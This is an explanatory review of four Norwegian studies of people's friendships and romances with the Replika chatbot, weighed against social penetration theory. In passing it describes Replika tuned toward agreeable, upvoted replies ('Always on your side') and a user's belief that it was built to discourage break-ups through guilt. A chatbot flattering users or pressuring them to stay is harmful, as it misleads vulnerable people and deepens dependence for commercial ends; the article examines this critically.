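# Petter Bae Brandtzæg's studies of human relationships with the Replika chatbot

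## The researchers, the chatbot and the theory

Replika is a social chatbot, a program for friendly, open-ended conversation, whereas most commercial chatbots handle tasks such as customer complaints. Between 2021 and 2023, the media researcher Petter Bae Brandtzæg and three colleagues in Norway published four studies of people who had befriended Replika or fallen in love with it. They call such a lasting bond a human–chatbot relationship, and they wanted to know how it forms and whether a theory about closeness between two humans can describe it.

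### Four papers, roughly two groups of people

Brandtzæg, Marita Skjuve and Følstad worked together on all four papers. Skjuve led three and built a doctoral thesis from them. *My Chatbot Companion* (2021) is based on interviews with people who already had a friendship with Replika. For *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), the researchers interviewed new users repeatedly. *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2023) also followed new users, but used questionnaires about self-disclosure, or telling another party about oneself. Brandtzæg led the fourth paper, *My AI Friend* (2022), which compares friendship with Replika to friendship between people.

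| Year | Lead author | Method | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Skjuve | Interviews looking back on an established relationship | 18 | How do relationships with a chatbot develop, and how do they affect the user's wider social life? |
| 2022 | Skjuve | Repeated interviews with new users over 12 weeks | 25 | How do these relationships form? |
| 2022 | Brandtzæg | One interview each, of about 20 minutes | 19 | How do users understand friendship with Replika, and how does it compare with human friendship? |
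| 2023 | Skjuve | Questionnaires every two weeks for 12 weeks | 28 | How do users understand self-disclosure to a chatbot, and how does it develop? |

Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad worked at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and Skjuve was also a doctoral fellow at the University of Oslo. Knut Inge Fostervold, who co-wrote the two interview papers that Skjuve led, was at the University of Oslo. Brandtzæg was affiliated with both institutions.

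The participants add up to 90, but some people were counted more than once. Skjuve notes in the thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), that the samples of the two twelve-week studies overlap. Brandtzæg and colleagues picked their 19 interviewees from an ongoing three-month study, which had interviews every four weeks and a questionnaire every fortnight and looks like the same project. The four papers therefore seem to rest on about two groups, the 18 people of the first study and one pool of newcomers. This makes agreement among the three later papers weaker support than agreement among three separate samples would be.

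All four papers use thematic analysis, in which researchers code what participants said or wrote and group the codes into recurring themes. This is a good way to learn what kinds of experience people have with a chatbot, but a poor way to learn how common they are.

### Replika in 2020

Eugenia Kuyda had the idea for Replika in 2015, after her best friend died in a traffic accident. She was then working for a San Francisco company that developed chatbots and decided to make one that resembled her friend, according to SINTEF's *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, a popular account of Skjuve's first study. She later extended the technology so that anyone could create a companion. The name reflects the idea that the chatbot might become a kind of copy of its user. SINTEF dates the release to 2016, but Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues date it to 2017 in *I tell him everything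 that I do*, an analysis of Reddit posts by Replika users. Replika had more than six million users by the time of the Norwegian studies.

In 2020 the app used GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Henriksen and colleagues describe a system in which one part selected a suitable reply from a stock and another generated a new reply. Luka, the company behind Replika, moved to its own model in 2021. Both GPT models were weak by 2026 standards, which is relevant to users' complaints about the conversation in these studies.

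Users could choose the chatbot's name, gender, birthday and looks. They could also set the type of relationship, which changed how Replika talked to them. The options included "friend", "romantic", "mentor" and "see where it goes". The romantic setting allowed sexual exchanges, in which the user typed asterisks to mark an action such as a kiss. Another setting let the app start conversations. Replika asked personal questions, mostly about work, family and life in general.

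SINTEF reports that Replika's relationship menu appeared only after Skjuve had finished the first round of interviews, so those 18 people had not begun by choosing "friend" or "romantic partner" from a list, as later participants could. This matters when comparing the first study with the others, because the change concerned what they were studying, people's relationships with the chatbot.

Brandtzæg and colleagues write that Replika learned more about its user with every conversation and that its personality developed as it did so. But their interviewees complained that Replika had trouble remembering conversations and earlier events, and that they had to avoid topics it could not follow. One woman in her fifties contrasted it with her friendships of ten to twenty years, in which she and her friends could laugh about their shared history. Replika presumably picked up some facts and habits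 of speech from users but lost most of their past exchanges, though the paper does not test this.

Replika today offers text, voice and video on phones and the web, with paid plans from $79.99 a year, according to the Tools.us.org listing *Replika AI Companion*, and the company counts more than 42 million registered users, as Ellerton (2026) reports in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*

### Social penetration theory

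The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how two people become close. They argue that closeness grows through self-disclosure, gradually and in a fairly fixed order. They picture a personality as an onion. The outer layers hold what anyone may know, such as a person's job or taste in films, and the core holds fears, convictions and private history. Disclosure cuts into the onion like a wedge. Its breadth is the number of topics a person talks about, and its depth is how personal the talk becomes. Either can be high while the other is low. Colleagues may chat about many topics without revealing anything personal, and someone may tell a stranger on a train one painful secret and little else.

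Altman and Taylor divide the process into four stages:

1. Orientation. People make small talk, follow the usual courtesies and show their public selves.
2. Exploratory affective exchange. They begin to give opinions and some feelings on moderately personal subjects. Many casual friendships stay here.
3. Affective exchange. They talk about private matters, and they can criticise each other and argue.
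4. Stable exchange. They are open about nearly everything, and each can predict how the other will react.

Movement through the stages is quick at first and then slows, because the inner layers are harder to reach. Most relationships stall before the fourth stage, according to the outline *Social Penetration Theory* from A First Look at Communication Theory, a widely used textbook. (For Replika, Skjuve and colleagues proposed a model with three stages.)

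What moves people along, or stops them, is a weighing of rewards and costs. Altman and Taylor took this part from the social exchange theory of John Thibaut and Harold Kelley. The outcome of a relationship is its rewards minus its costs, and a person compares that outcome with two standards. The comparison level, CL, is what the person has come to expect from relationships of this kind; an outcome above it feels satisfying. The comparison level of alternatives, CLalt, is the best outcome available elsewhere, including being alone; an outcome above it gives the person a reason to stay. Somebody can therefore remain in an unhappy relationship because every alternative looks worse. Conditions for disclosure are best when, for both parties,

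Outcome > CLalt > CL.

Each then prefers this relationship to the alternatives, and the alternatives are themselves good enough that neither feels trapped.

Reciprocity matters most early in a relationship. Telling someone a private thing is risky because the listener may disapprove or pass it on. *Getting acquainted*, a paper on how children form relationships with robots, gives the standard explanation that a partner who discloses something in return balances the risk.

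Suppose Nora joins a climbing club and shares a rope with Jonas. For some weeks they talk about routes and films. Then Nora admits that she finds her job pointless, and Jonas answers that he nearly quit his own last year. Some months later she tells him that she has not spoken to her brother since they quarrelled over who should look after their mother. Jonas might think her selfish or repeat the story at the club. Instead he listens, and tells her how his parents' divorce split his own family. Nora now knows something about him that he would not want repeated either, and they talk more openly the next time her brother comes up. If Jonas had changed the subject, confiding in him would have seemed riskier, and Nora would probably have gone back to talking about routes.

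According to the theory, relationships break down in the opposite direction. Nora would stop mentioning her brother, then her job, until she talked only about climbing. Altman and Taylor compared this process to a film shown in reverse.

Other researchers have disputed much of social penetration theory. McGraw Hill's textbook page *Social Penetration Theory* collects several of the objections. Leslie Baxter found that break-ups have elements of their own and do not simply reverse the way a relationship developed. Valerian Derlega and colleagues argued that disclosure and closeness need not grow together in small, continuous steps. Altman later revised his position and held that people in close relationships are pulled towards privacy as well as openness. In 1987 Taylor and Altman themselves remarked that few researchers had directly tested the theory's propositions. In the abstract of *A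 longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues report that bonds with Replika formed "mostly in line" with the theory. However, the theory is a model of human relationships and may not fit even those especially well.

### Why a chatbot is a hard case

If Nora had confided in Replika instead of Jonas, the app could have produced a sentence about a painful divorce, but no divorce would have taken place. Brandtzæg and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no real experiences or needs, so it cannot truthfully tell anyone about its own. Nora would also learn nothing she could use against it. Only she would be taking a risk, whereas the early stages of the theory depend heavily on both sides taking risks.

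The evidence is mixed on whether imitation disclosure can have the same effect. Brandtzæg and colleagues cite one study in which a chatbot that talked about itself led users to disclose more, and another suggesting that users may find such talk surreal and irrelevant. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) reviews newer findings that are also mixed, including a case where even a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to produce intimacy.

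A second difficulty is that Replika cannot leave. The condition for disclosure given above applies to both parties, but its terms have no meaning for a chatbot because it expects nothing from relationships and has no alternatives to compare. Some interviewees in *My AI Friend* had noticed that Replika could not leave. One man in his fifties said that it was "not completely free in the relationship". A friend ordinarily stays by choice, and that choice seems to be part of the value of friendship.

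The same absences also make confiding less risky, because a listener with no opinion of Nora cannot come to think less of her. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, an article from relationship science, describes an experiment in which undergraduates talked with a person face to face, with a person online, or with Replika. Those who talked with Replika reported less concern about how they presented themselves. According to the theory, people should disclose more when confiding is less risky, perhaps much earlier than they would with another person. The theory therefore suggests both that the relationship should stall, because it lacks real reciprocity, and that it should develop quickly, because so little is at risk.

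In the thesis, Skjuve keeps the theory but amends it so that disclosure need not be mutual and trust in a chatbot has a practical and an emotional component. The amendment is reasonable, but it weakens the theory's explanation of closeness, which originally relied heavily on mutual disclosure.

The theory also does not account for a third party that owns one of the friends. Luka could alter Replika, charge for it or withdraw it, and Skjuve told SINTEF that this gave the company a troubling power over users, some of whom could not imagine deleting the app. Luka used that power in 2023, when it removed erotic role-play.

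### Social actors or illusions

Long before Replika, researchers had found that people treat computers socially. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and were polite to them. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, though presumably few of them believed that a computer had feelings. Nass and Moon concluded that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, out of habit, when a machine shows enough social cues. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" claim.

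It has needed some updating. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane to trigger the effect. They also describe a rival account, in which people develop habits specific to talking with machines rather than only reusing the ones they have for talking with each other. If that is right, a theory of human friendship may be the wrong starting point for studying relationships with Replika.

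The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle objects to such relationships on other grounds. Brandtzæg and colleagues cite Turkle's 2011 work for the view that any friendship a robot provides is illusory, and Turkle has not softened that view since. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle warned that life online had accustomed people to "the feeling of intimacy without the demands of reciprocity". The announcement on Turkle's website of a conversation the following year, *Who Do We Become When We Talk to Machines?* (2024), was blunter: "Machines have no friendship to offer".

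Nass and Moon could be entirely right about how people treat machines, and Turkle about what people get in return, because a person may be polite to a machine, confide in it and miss it, and still have no friend. The Norwegian interviews are a weak test of Nass and Moon's claim that this behaviour is mindless, since asking people to define their friendship with a chatbot prompts them to think about it. The interviews are more relevant to Turkle's worry about reciprocity, because Brandtzæg and colleagues asked each participant whether the friendship was reciprocal. But the answers record how the friendship seemed to the user, and Turkle already accepts that users feel intimacy.

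## Interviews with people who already had a relationship with Replika

For the 2021 study, Skjuve looked for volunteers in online groups such as Facebook pages for Replika users. Eleven men and seven women from around the world, with an average age of 36, volunteered. She interviewed them by telephone about why they had started using Replika, how the relationship had developed and what they got out of it. Most described a friendship, and others described something romantic or intimate, though SINTEF reports that some of them did not call Replika a boyfriend or girlfriend.

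### From curiosity to a stable bond

Most of the 18 interviewees tried Replika out of curiosity about the technology, not to find a companion. One recalled that it had been "sort of a fun little thing to do" before the relationship became close. Skjuve and colleagues used such recollections to model how a bond with a chatbot develops. Xie and Pentina, in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (2022), name the model's three stages exploratory, affective and stable.

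In the exploratory stage, conversation is superficial and users return out of curiosity. In the affective stage, they come to trust the chatbot, tell it more about themselves and become emotionally involved. In the stable stage, they may talk to it less often, but according to the abstract of *My chatbot companion*, the relationship can still have considerable emotional and social value.

Social penetration theory has four stages, but the same names refer to different stages in the Replika study. Altman and Taylor call their second stage "exploratory", while the exploratory stage with Replika is closer to their first, orientation, except that the user is trying out software and doesn't need to make a good impression on it. The affective stage with Replika seems to cover both of the theory's middle stages. Nora, the climber in the earlier example, needed months to get from talking about routes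 to talking about her brother, whereas Replika users apparently went from small talk to feelings with much less in between. Skjuve and colleagues list this "rapid onset of affective exploration" among their main findings.

The final stage has the same name in both models, but for Altman and Taylor it is the point of greatest openness, while with Replika it means that an intense period is over and the user still values the relationship. Less frequent conversation could also be an early sign that the relationship is fading, and it is hard to tell a settled relationship from a fading one by interviewing people who still feel close to their chatbot.

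### Why people confided so early

Skjuve told SINTEF that people shared secrets with Replika sooner than they would with another person because they did not risk being judged. They talked about what they were doing that day, their families and philosophy, and about difficult subjects that they kept from everyone else. An earlier study of app reviews, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020), similarly describes reviewers who told Replika things they would normally hesitate to tell other people. One wrote, "Your fear of judgement is absolutely gone". Under the theory, people should confide early when the risk is so low.

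The interviewees found Replika accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, and Skjuve and colleagues list these among the qualities that helped the relationship develop. The company designed Replika to have these qualities and advertised it as a companion that was "Always on your side". According to Xie and Pentina, the app chose among about a million stored replies based on how often users had upvoted them. If a user had asked Replika whether she had treated her brother badly, a reply that said yes would presumably have had few upvotes. Some of the acceptance that users valued may therefore have come from other users' preference for hearing nice things.

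Disclosure also depended on trust, which Skjuve and colleagues found to have a practical and an affective basis. Practical trust presumably concerns whether the product works as it should and keeps what people type private. Affective trust is closer to what Nora feels when she decides that Jonas will not think less of her. The two are hard to separate in a human friendship, where repeating a secret breaks both, but a Replika user can be right that the chatbot will never gossip and still not know what the company does with the conversation. According to Xie and Pentina, Replika's developers trained their version of GPT-3 on conversations that users had shared. Guro Skåltveit of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, who did not know Replika, told SINTEF that anyone using such a service should read its privacy policy, and that she would not share anything personal with a service that had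 none.

### Wellbeing, isolation and stigma

The interviewees described Replika's effect on their lives mostly favourably. Many said that they understood themselves and their problems better. One used Replika to work out how they felt about people who had upset them, and another said that it had repeatedly encouraged her to take up her old hobbies, which enriched her life. Some became more confident with other people. One explained that feeling comfortable with Replika had made them comfortable talking to others too, which suggests that the chatbot wasn't simply replacing human company.

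The effect on social life was mixed, however. Skjuve told SINTEF that Replika may have led some users to isolate themselves more, without seeing this as a bad thing. If people see less of their friends and do not mind, a study of perceived wellbeing will not detect any harm this does them.

Users also sensed a stigma around having a relationship with a chatbot. This stigma has persisted even though the technology has changed since 2020. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, found that many felt ashamed the whole time their relationship was deepening, because they thought others looked down on dating an AI. Stigma may contribute to isolation, since people who hide an important relationship from their friends have less to talk to them about. The 2021 findings do not establish whether this happened.

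### What people remember

All 18 accounts are recollections by people whose relationship with Replika had worked. Someone who now feels close to Replika may remember the early weeks as a step towards that closeness, although they were only passing the time then. People may also have described a casual beginning, a period of intensity and a settled affection partly because that is a familiar love story. The order of the stages is therefore less certain than the fact that these people became attached.

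The model also leaves out everyone who stopped during the exploratory stage. A man who found Replika dull and deleted it after two days had no reason to join a Facebook page about it. Nobody can tell from these interviews how many such people there were for each one who became attached, or why some became attached and others didn't.

Other researchers who study Replika users have run into the same difficulty. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) lists as a limitation that people found through Reddit and Discord may be unusually loyal users. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School made a similar point about Reddit to Boles (2026) and said he expected the average person to react less strongly than these users. Stigma probably narrows the group further, because people embarrassed by the relationship are less likely to discuss it with a researcher.

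The wellbeing findings also lack a comparison group. Someone who downloads a companion app when lonely may feel better a few months later anyway. The interviews show that some people credit Replika with helping them, and what those people think helped, but they cannot show that Replika caused the improvement.

Still, 18 volunteers are enough to show that some people could become attached to a chatbot as limited as Replika was then. Their complaints deserve more weight than their praise, because loyal users have little reason to make up complaints.

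### The company's power over its users

Skjuve worried most about the company behind Replika. When SINTEF interviewed her, Replika was free, but the company planned to put it behind a paywall within six months. She expected some users to feel that the company had lured them into a relationship and was now charging them to talk to their friend or partner.

Something close to this happened. By the time of Xie and Pentina's study, the free version offered only the "friend" setting, and users had to pay for a romantic partner or a mentor. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some experienced the change as a romantic rejection. De Freitas and colleagues analysed posts from the Replika forum on Reddit for the 30 days before and after the removal. Boles reports that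 the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent. Skjuve had identified the danger well before this, from interviews with people who were mostly happy with Replika.

### Nineteen people on what a friend is

For the 2022 paper, Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad asked what users meant when they called Replika a friend. They chose the 19 participants because each had earlier described their relationship with Replika as a friendship. They conducted the interviews in English over Microsoft Teams between December 2020 and January 2021. Each participant received a $50 gift card.

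Of the 19 people interviewed, 12 were men, six were women and one was non-binary. Ten were single. Five had already ended the friendship with Replika, and four of those five had a human partner. These numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that attachment to Replika lasts.

The interviewer first asked participants to think of a human friend and define friendship, and then to define their friendship with Replika. The interviewer then asked three questions about whether the friendship was voluntary, long-lasting and mutual, and finally asked participants to compare it directly with a human relationship. This order made comparison easy, but it also meant that all participants judged Replika by a definition of friendship they had just given.

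Brandtzæg and colleagues sorted the transcripts into 82 initial codes and combined these into four themes, which were reciprocity, trust, similarity and availability. They found all four in what people said about human friends and about Replika. This overlap is partly to be expected, because the researchers had listed characteristics of friendship beforehand, including reciprocity, trust and similarity, and stopped looking for new themes once the interviews covered the list adequately. Availability is the more interesting theme because it was not on the list.

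The paper defines the words it uses for numbers of participants, which is unusual for a study of this kind. "A few" means one to three participants, "some" four to ten, "most" 11 to 16 and "nearly all" 17 or more.

### Human friends and Replika compared

Most participants described human friendship as reciprocal. One woman in her fifties said that a friend "cares about your wellbeing like you care about theirs". Most also used words such as "us" and "each other" when talking about Replika. A woman in her twenties said that she and Replika looked after each other, and that it would reach out when it felt lonely. The app had a setting that let it start conversations, which may fully explain the messages she described. One man thought that he and Replika had both grown through knowing each other.

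But most participants also described a friendship that was about "me". Replika was always interested in whatever they wanted to discuss, asked them questions and seemed to have nobody else. Since "most" means at least 11 of 19, at least three people must have described the friendship in both ways. The two descriptions can be consistent, because a user can feel that they and Replika care about each other and also notice that they only talk about the user.

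Some participants felt responsible for Replika because it had no one else to rely on. A few said this made the friendship feel less voluntary, because they would feel guilty about ending it. A man in his fifties believed that the developers had programmed Replika to try hard to prevent a break-up, whatever the user said. The researchers themselves say that Replika has no needs, but a company that earns money from subscriptions has no obvious reason to relieve users' guilt about leaving.

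Participants described trusting both human friends and Replika, but in different ways. They trusted a human friend to stand by them in difficult times and to be honest, even when the honesty was unwelcome. They trusted Replika because it had no bad intentions and they could tell it anything. Trusting a friend therefore meant expecting the friend to do something, possibly at some sacrifice, while trusting Replika mostly meant believing that nothing bad would follow. That belief presumably mattered a good deal to the few participants who worried that they bored or annoyed their human friends. One man who trusted Replika's intentions still said that he needed more contact with real people.

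The clearest result was about similarity. Participants wanted human friends who had been through similar things, or who could at least relate to them, and nearly all said Replika lacked this. Some attributed this to its lack of real emotions or experiences, and others to the poor memory and conversation described earlier. Better software could fix the memory and conversation but could not give Replika real experiences.

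Replika's greatest advantage over human friends was its availability. Human friends had jobs, families and other friends, whereas the man in his fifties said Replika was "in a state of animated suspension" between his conversations with it. One woman could talk to Replika when she woke in the night and could not sleep. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* gave the same reason for staying with an AI partner, including one whose friends were busy and lived in other cities.

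One woman called Replika "friendship lite", better than no friends but no replacement for them. A few interviewees compared it to a game or an imaginary friend, and a few considered it the same as a human friendship. Brandtzæg and colleagues write that few found it deeper or more intimate than friendship with a person, yet they conclude that such friendships may enable "deep connections and conversations". The evidence is considerably better for easy conversation than for deep connection.

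### Is a personalised friendship a friendship?

Brandtzæg and colleagues call these users' relationship with Replika a personalised friendship, one that centres on the user's needs and interests. They see it as continuing a trend described by the sociologist Barry Wellman, whose theory of networked individualism holds that people have moved from close-knit groups, such as the household, to loose networks that each person assembles around themselves. Social media made such networks easier to manage and broadened the word "friend" to cover almost any contact. A companion that adapts to one person would broaden it further. On this view, people can already have a real friendship with a chatbot. Turkle holds that such friendship is an illusion, and an experiment with the chatbot Mitsuku had suggested that it was still out of reach.

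The paper uses the *APA Dictionary of Psychology* definition of friendship as a voluntary, fairly long-lasting relationship between two or more people who tend to care about each other's needs and interests as well as their own desires. According to the dictionary, friendships often grow out of shared experiences through which people learn that they enjoy each other's company.

Even if the definition included Replika, which is not a person, the relationship would still have to be voluntary. Users chose it, but Replika could neither refuse nor leave. Users were often sincerely concerned about Replika's needs, but it had none. When the interviewer asked whether Replika had found the relationship equally gratifying, users could only guess. It is also doubtful that the friendships were "long-lasting". Most participants described theirs as long-term, but if they came from the group of newcomers,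 as they probably did, many of these friendships were a few months old.

Many human friendships are also lopsided. People stay friends with someone who is too ill to give much back, or who only talks about himself. The definition allows for this, since it says only that friends *tend* to care about each other's needs. But these friends can still object to something or end the friendship. Replika could be made to refuse, but the refusal would be another feature of the product.

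The researchers acknowledge that their framework fits human friendship better than friendship with a chatbot, and that participants who perceived reciprocity still did not feel that the friendship was real. They argue that dependence and imbalance, which people usually consider unhealthy between humans, are natural in a friendship with a chatbot, and that this is a new form of friendship with its own characteristics. In *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026), Leyla Dogruel and colleagues reached a similar position and called the relationships hybrid, after interviewing 12 Replika users, who benefited emotionally without expecting reciprocity.

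This answer describes the users' experience well, but it does not justify calling the relationship a friendship. If a friendship needs two parties who could each have chosen otherwise, a personalised friendship is something else that feels like one in certain respects. If it does not, the definition has changed, and the paper's comparison with Facebook is less reassuring than it is meant to be, because few people think that being Facebook friends makes two people friends. Skjuve has since defended a claim that is easier to accept, because a person can have a real relationship with something that is not a friend. In *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* (2026), a forskning.no article produced by the University of Oslo, she concludes that the relationships and the feelings are real, and that the only difference is that the relationship is with something other than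 a human.

Brandtzæg and colleagues also name risks that their study did not properly cover. Users might trust a chatbot too much or become too attached to it, and habits from these friendships might spill over into friendships with people. Companies might manipulate users, or use algorithms to draw them into addictive relationships. The researchers note that such friendships are often commercially motivated. One participant said that a user has "a lot of power with Replika", because it does what the user wants. He could steer his conversations, but the company decided what Replika was. The interview guide contains no question about the company.

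## Following new users for twelve weeks

The first study relied on what attached users remembered of their early weeks with Replika. For the next two, the team recruited new users and questioned them repeatedly over 12 weeks, as a relationship formed or failed to form. Earlier findings also conflicted. The 2021 interviewees remembered confiding in Replika more and more, but Brandtzæg and colleagues note that the Mitsuku experiment suggested people may tell a chatbot less over time.

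*Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* reports a survey that asked Replika users why they had first contacted the chatbot. The survey could not establish whether they kept using it for the same reasons. Someone may download Replika out of curiosity and still be talking to it a month later because she is lonely, so researchers have to question new users at least twice to find out whether their reasons change.

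### Gradual, but not for everyone

Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 new users for the 2022 study. According to the abstract of *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, the relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts. But people varied a good deal in when they began to share things about themselves and in how the relationship went afterwards.

"Gradually" is hard to reconcile with the first study, whose main findings included a rapid onset of emotional exploration. The 2021 interviewees may have remembered several slow weeks as one quick beginning. They were also people whose relationships had worked, and relationships that start quickly may be more likely to last. The new users provide better evidence on timing because they only had to remember events since their previous interview.

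Variation in the order of disclosure would count against the theory more than variation in speed. Altman and Taylor never claimed that everyone moves at the same speed, and they expected most relationships to stall, but they were stricter about the order, from small talk to private history. The theory allows for one new user confiding in Replika in the second week and another in the eighth. It fits less well with a user who described a bereavement on the first evening and talked only about films from then on, because she would have gone through the stages backwards. The phrase "mostly in line" could cover both cases.

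### What drew people closer and what drove them away

People appeared to grow closer to Replika because it could take part in many kinds of interaction and met deeper needs for social contact and self-reflection.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes eight themes in what users did with their chatbots, based on an analysis of more than 35,000 posts on Replika's Reddit forum. Users told Replika secrets and opinions, but they also engaged in play and fantasy with it. This is awkward for a theory built on disclosure, because a user who spends an evening exploring an imaginary castle with Replika may well feel closer to it without having revealed anything about herself.

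If the friendship interviewees came from this study, as seems likely, it was still running in the winter of 2020–21, when the pandemic kept many people away from their friends. The need for social contact may have been unusually strong then, making a chatbot that is always available more valuable than in an ordinary winter.

One woman in her twenties from the friendship study said that through "training" with Replika she was "getting better with people now", and she may have been right. But the researchers regularly asked participants about their relationship with the chatbot, and some of the self-reflection that people credited to Replika could have come from answering those questions.

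Unpredictable events and technical difficulties held relationships back and could end them. Unpredictability is a particular problem under social penetration theory because, in the theory's final stage, each person can predict how the other will react. If Jonas, the climber in the earlier example, became distant after a quarrel, Nora would at least know about the quarrel. A Replika user may have no such explanation when their companion suddenly behaves differently.

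By contrast, the 12 Replika users interviewed by Dogruel and colleagues acknowledged its memory problems but did not let them interfere much. Replika may have improved by then, or people who could not tolerate the faults may have left before the interviews. The greatest advantage of the 2022 study over the first one is that it followed people from the start, which is the best way to include those who leave.

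Not everyone who left Replika had disliked it. In the friendship study, Brandtzæg and colleagues list one woman's friendship with Replika as ended, although she said, "I really love my Replika, honestly". She was in her fifties and had talked to it when she could not sleep.

### Many topics, then fewer

The 28 new users who answered questionnaires every two weeks for the 2023 study talked with Replika about a wide range of topics, from emotional problems to everyday activities. This range is probably typical of Replika users. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another set of responses, in which almost all of 66 users listed several topics they often discussed with the chatbot, including science, mental health, sex and current events.

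The range of subjects users discussed with Replika could narrow as the relationship matured, according to the abstract of *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships*. Social penetration theory predicts the reverse, since people in its final stage are open about nearly everything. The narrowing also doesn't look like the theory's account of a break-up, in which people withdraw the most private subjects first. Perhaps users tried everything once and kept what they liked. They may also have learned which subjects Replika could not follow, as some interviewees in the friendship study had. In that case, the narrowing reflects the limits of a 2020 chatbot more than the closeness of the relationship.

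The depth of users' disclosure developed in at least four ways, depending partly on the rewards and costs they perceived. The abstract does not describe these patterns. Altman and Taylor describe one route towards closeness, on which disclosure deepens quickly and then more slowly, and one route away from it. At least two of the four patterns must therefore differ from both routes.

*A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development*, Skjuve's thesis, gives increased self-reflection as an example of a reward from the interview study, and technical limitations and instability as examples of costs. Suppose Nora tells Replika about the quarrel with her brother, and its questions help her see that she is mostly angry with herself. She has a reason to say more the next evening. If Replika then asks whether she has any siblings, she may go back to telling it about her day.

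Another user might hardly mind, because he never expected software to remember. In the theory, people judge a relationship against what they have come to expect from similar relationships. Few people had been friends with a chatbot in 2020, so users' expectations could differ widely, which may be one reason the same app produced several patterns.

### When talk about lunch is personal

Participants in the 2023 study could experience conversations about daily activities, play and fantasy as personal or intimate. This is the study's most interesting result because it calls into question how researchers measure depth.

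The onion picture ranks subjects by how close they lie to the core of a personality. A researcher could therefore grade a conversation by its subjects, placing lunch near the surface and the quarrel with the brother further in. But suppose Nora lives alone and tells Replika every evening what she had for lunch and who annoyed her at work. Nobody else asks, and the last person she told such things was her mother. Nora might consider this the most intimate conversation of her day, even though the researcher would call it small talk.

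The alternative is to ask the user. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people respond to personalised language models over time, defines depth as how personal or intimate the shared information "is perceived to be". It measures disclosure with questionnaires and, separately, by detecting it in participants' messages. Using both is sensible because people like Nora can be identified only where the two measures disagree.

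Relying on the user's judgement alone makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Nora may find an exchange about lunch intimate because she already feels close to Replika. Perceived depth would then rise with closeness, as the theory predicts, even though her disclosures had not changed and the closeness had come from something else. The 2023 study gives good reason to think that topic is a poor guide to depth, but perceived depth cannot simply replace it as evidence that disclosure causes closeness.

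### Changing the theory

Skjuve's thesis proposes that social penetration theory should accept one-sided disclosure and divide trust into practical and affective components. Both changes came out of the first study, so the team had an amended theory before it reported on the newcomers. The two longitudinal studies could in principle have tested that theory, but they mostly added detail. They found that relationships could take more than one course. The thesis explains the differences by rewards and costs, though its abstract says only that these are "assumed" to be the cause.

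Without mutual disclosure, the theory needs another explanation of why confiding would lead to closeness and not just relief. People confide in diaries for years without feeling close to them. Unlike a diary, Replika answers attentively and kindly, so the amended theory probably needs to focus more on being answered than on disclosing.

### Could the amended theory be wrong?

A theory that no longer requires mutual disclosure, allows several patterns of depth and defines depth by what users consider deep runs some risk of fitting any case, as the imaginary castle shows. A person who grew close to Replika only through games would once have been a counterexample, because she had disclosed nothing. Now her case supports the theory if she says the games felt personal.

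Rewards and costs are just as flexible if researchers identify them afterwards. They can find something a participant liked about Replika if she stays, or something that annoyed her if she leaves. To test this part of the theory, they would need to ask participants about rewards and costs in week two and use the answers to predict who would be confiding more in week six.

Researchers could also compare newcomers given a chatbot that seems to disclose things about itself with newcomers given one that doesn't. The original theory implies that such disclosure should bring people closer to the chatbot, especially early on, whereas the amended version implies that they can become close without it. The distinction between practical and affective trust is testable too, since news of a data leak should damage practical trust more. If the two always rose and fell together, there would be little point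 in separating them.

The theory also predicts that people with better alternatives are more likely to leave. In the friendship study, four of the nine participants with a human partner had ended the friendship with Replika, compared with one of the ten who were single. This fits the prediction if a partner counts as a better alternative, but with so few people, a split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

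Researchers have since begun to compare disclosure with rival explanations. Hwang and colleagues measured the depth of disclosure alongside many other factors and found that perceived agency, engagement and a sense of social bond were most strongly associated with how companions affected users. This finding is not clear evidence against the theory, because their definition of engagement includes exchanging personal information.

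The amended theory can therefore be proved wrong, but only if researchers decide in advance what counts as depth, a reward or a cost. The Norwegian researchers set out to learn what users meant by such things, a reasonable first step. For now, the theory is more useful for describing a relationship with a chatbot than for predicting one.

### The same people in several papers

The two longitudinal papers share participants, and the friendship interviewees probably came from the same group. The stronger evidence for this is the matching schedule of interviews and questionnaires. All three papers also list the same Research Council of Norway grant, number 270940, but a grant can pay for several projects.

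If everyone in the smaller samples also belonged to the group of 28, the four papers cover only 46 different people, those 28 plus the 18 from the first study. The true number may be higher, but it is very unlikely to be near 90.

If one newcomer told the interviewer that she confided in Replika because it never judged her, wrote the same in a questionnaire, and repeated it in the friendship interview, three papers would contain the same person's view. The repetition would have some value because people may write things they would not say aloud, so agreement between her spoken and written answers would suggest that the method did not produce them. It would not make the finding any more likely to hold for other users.

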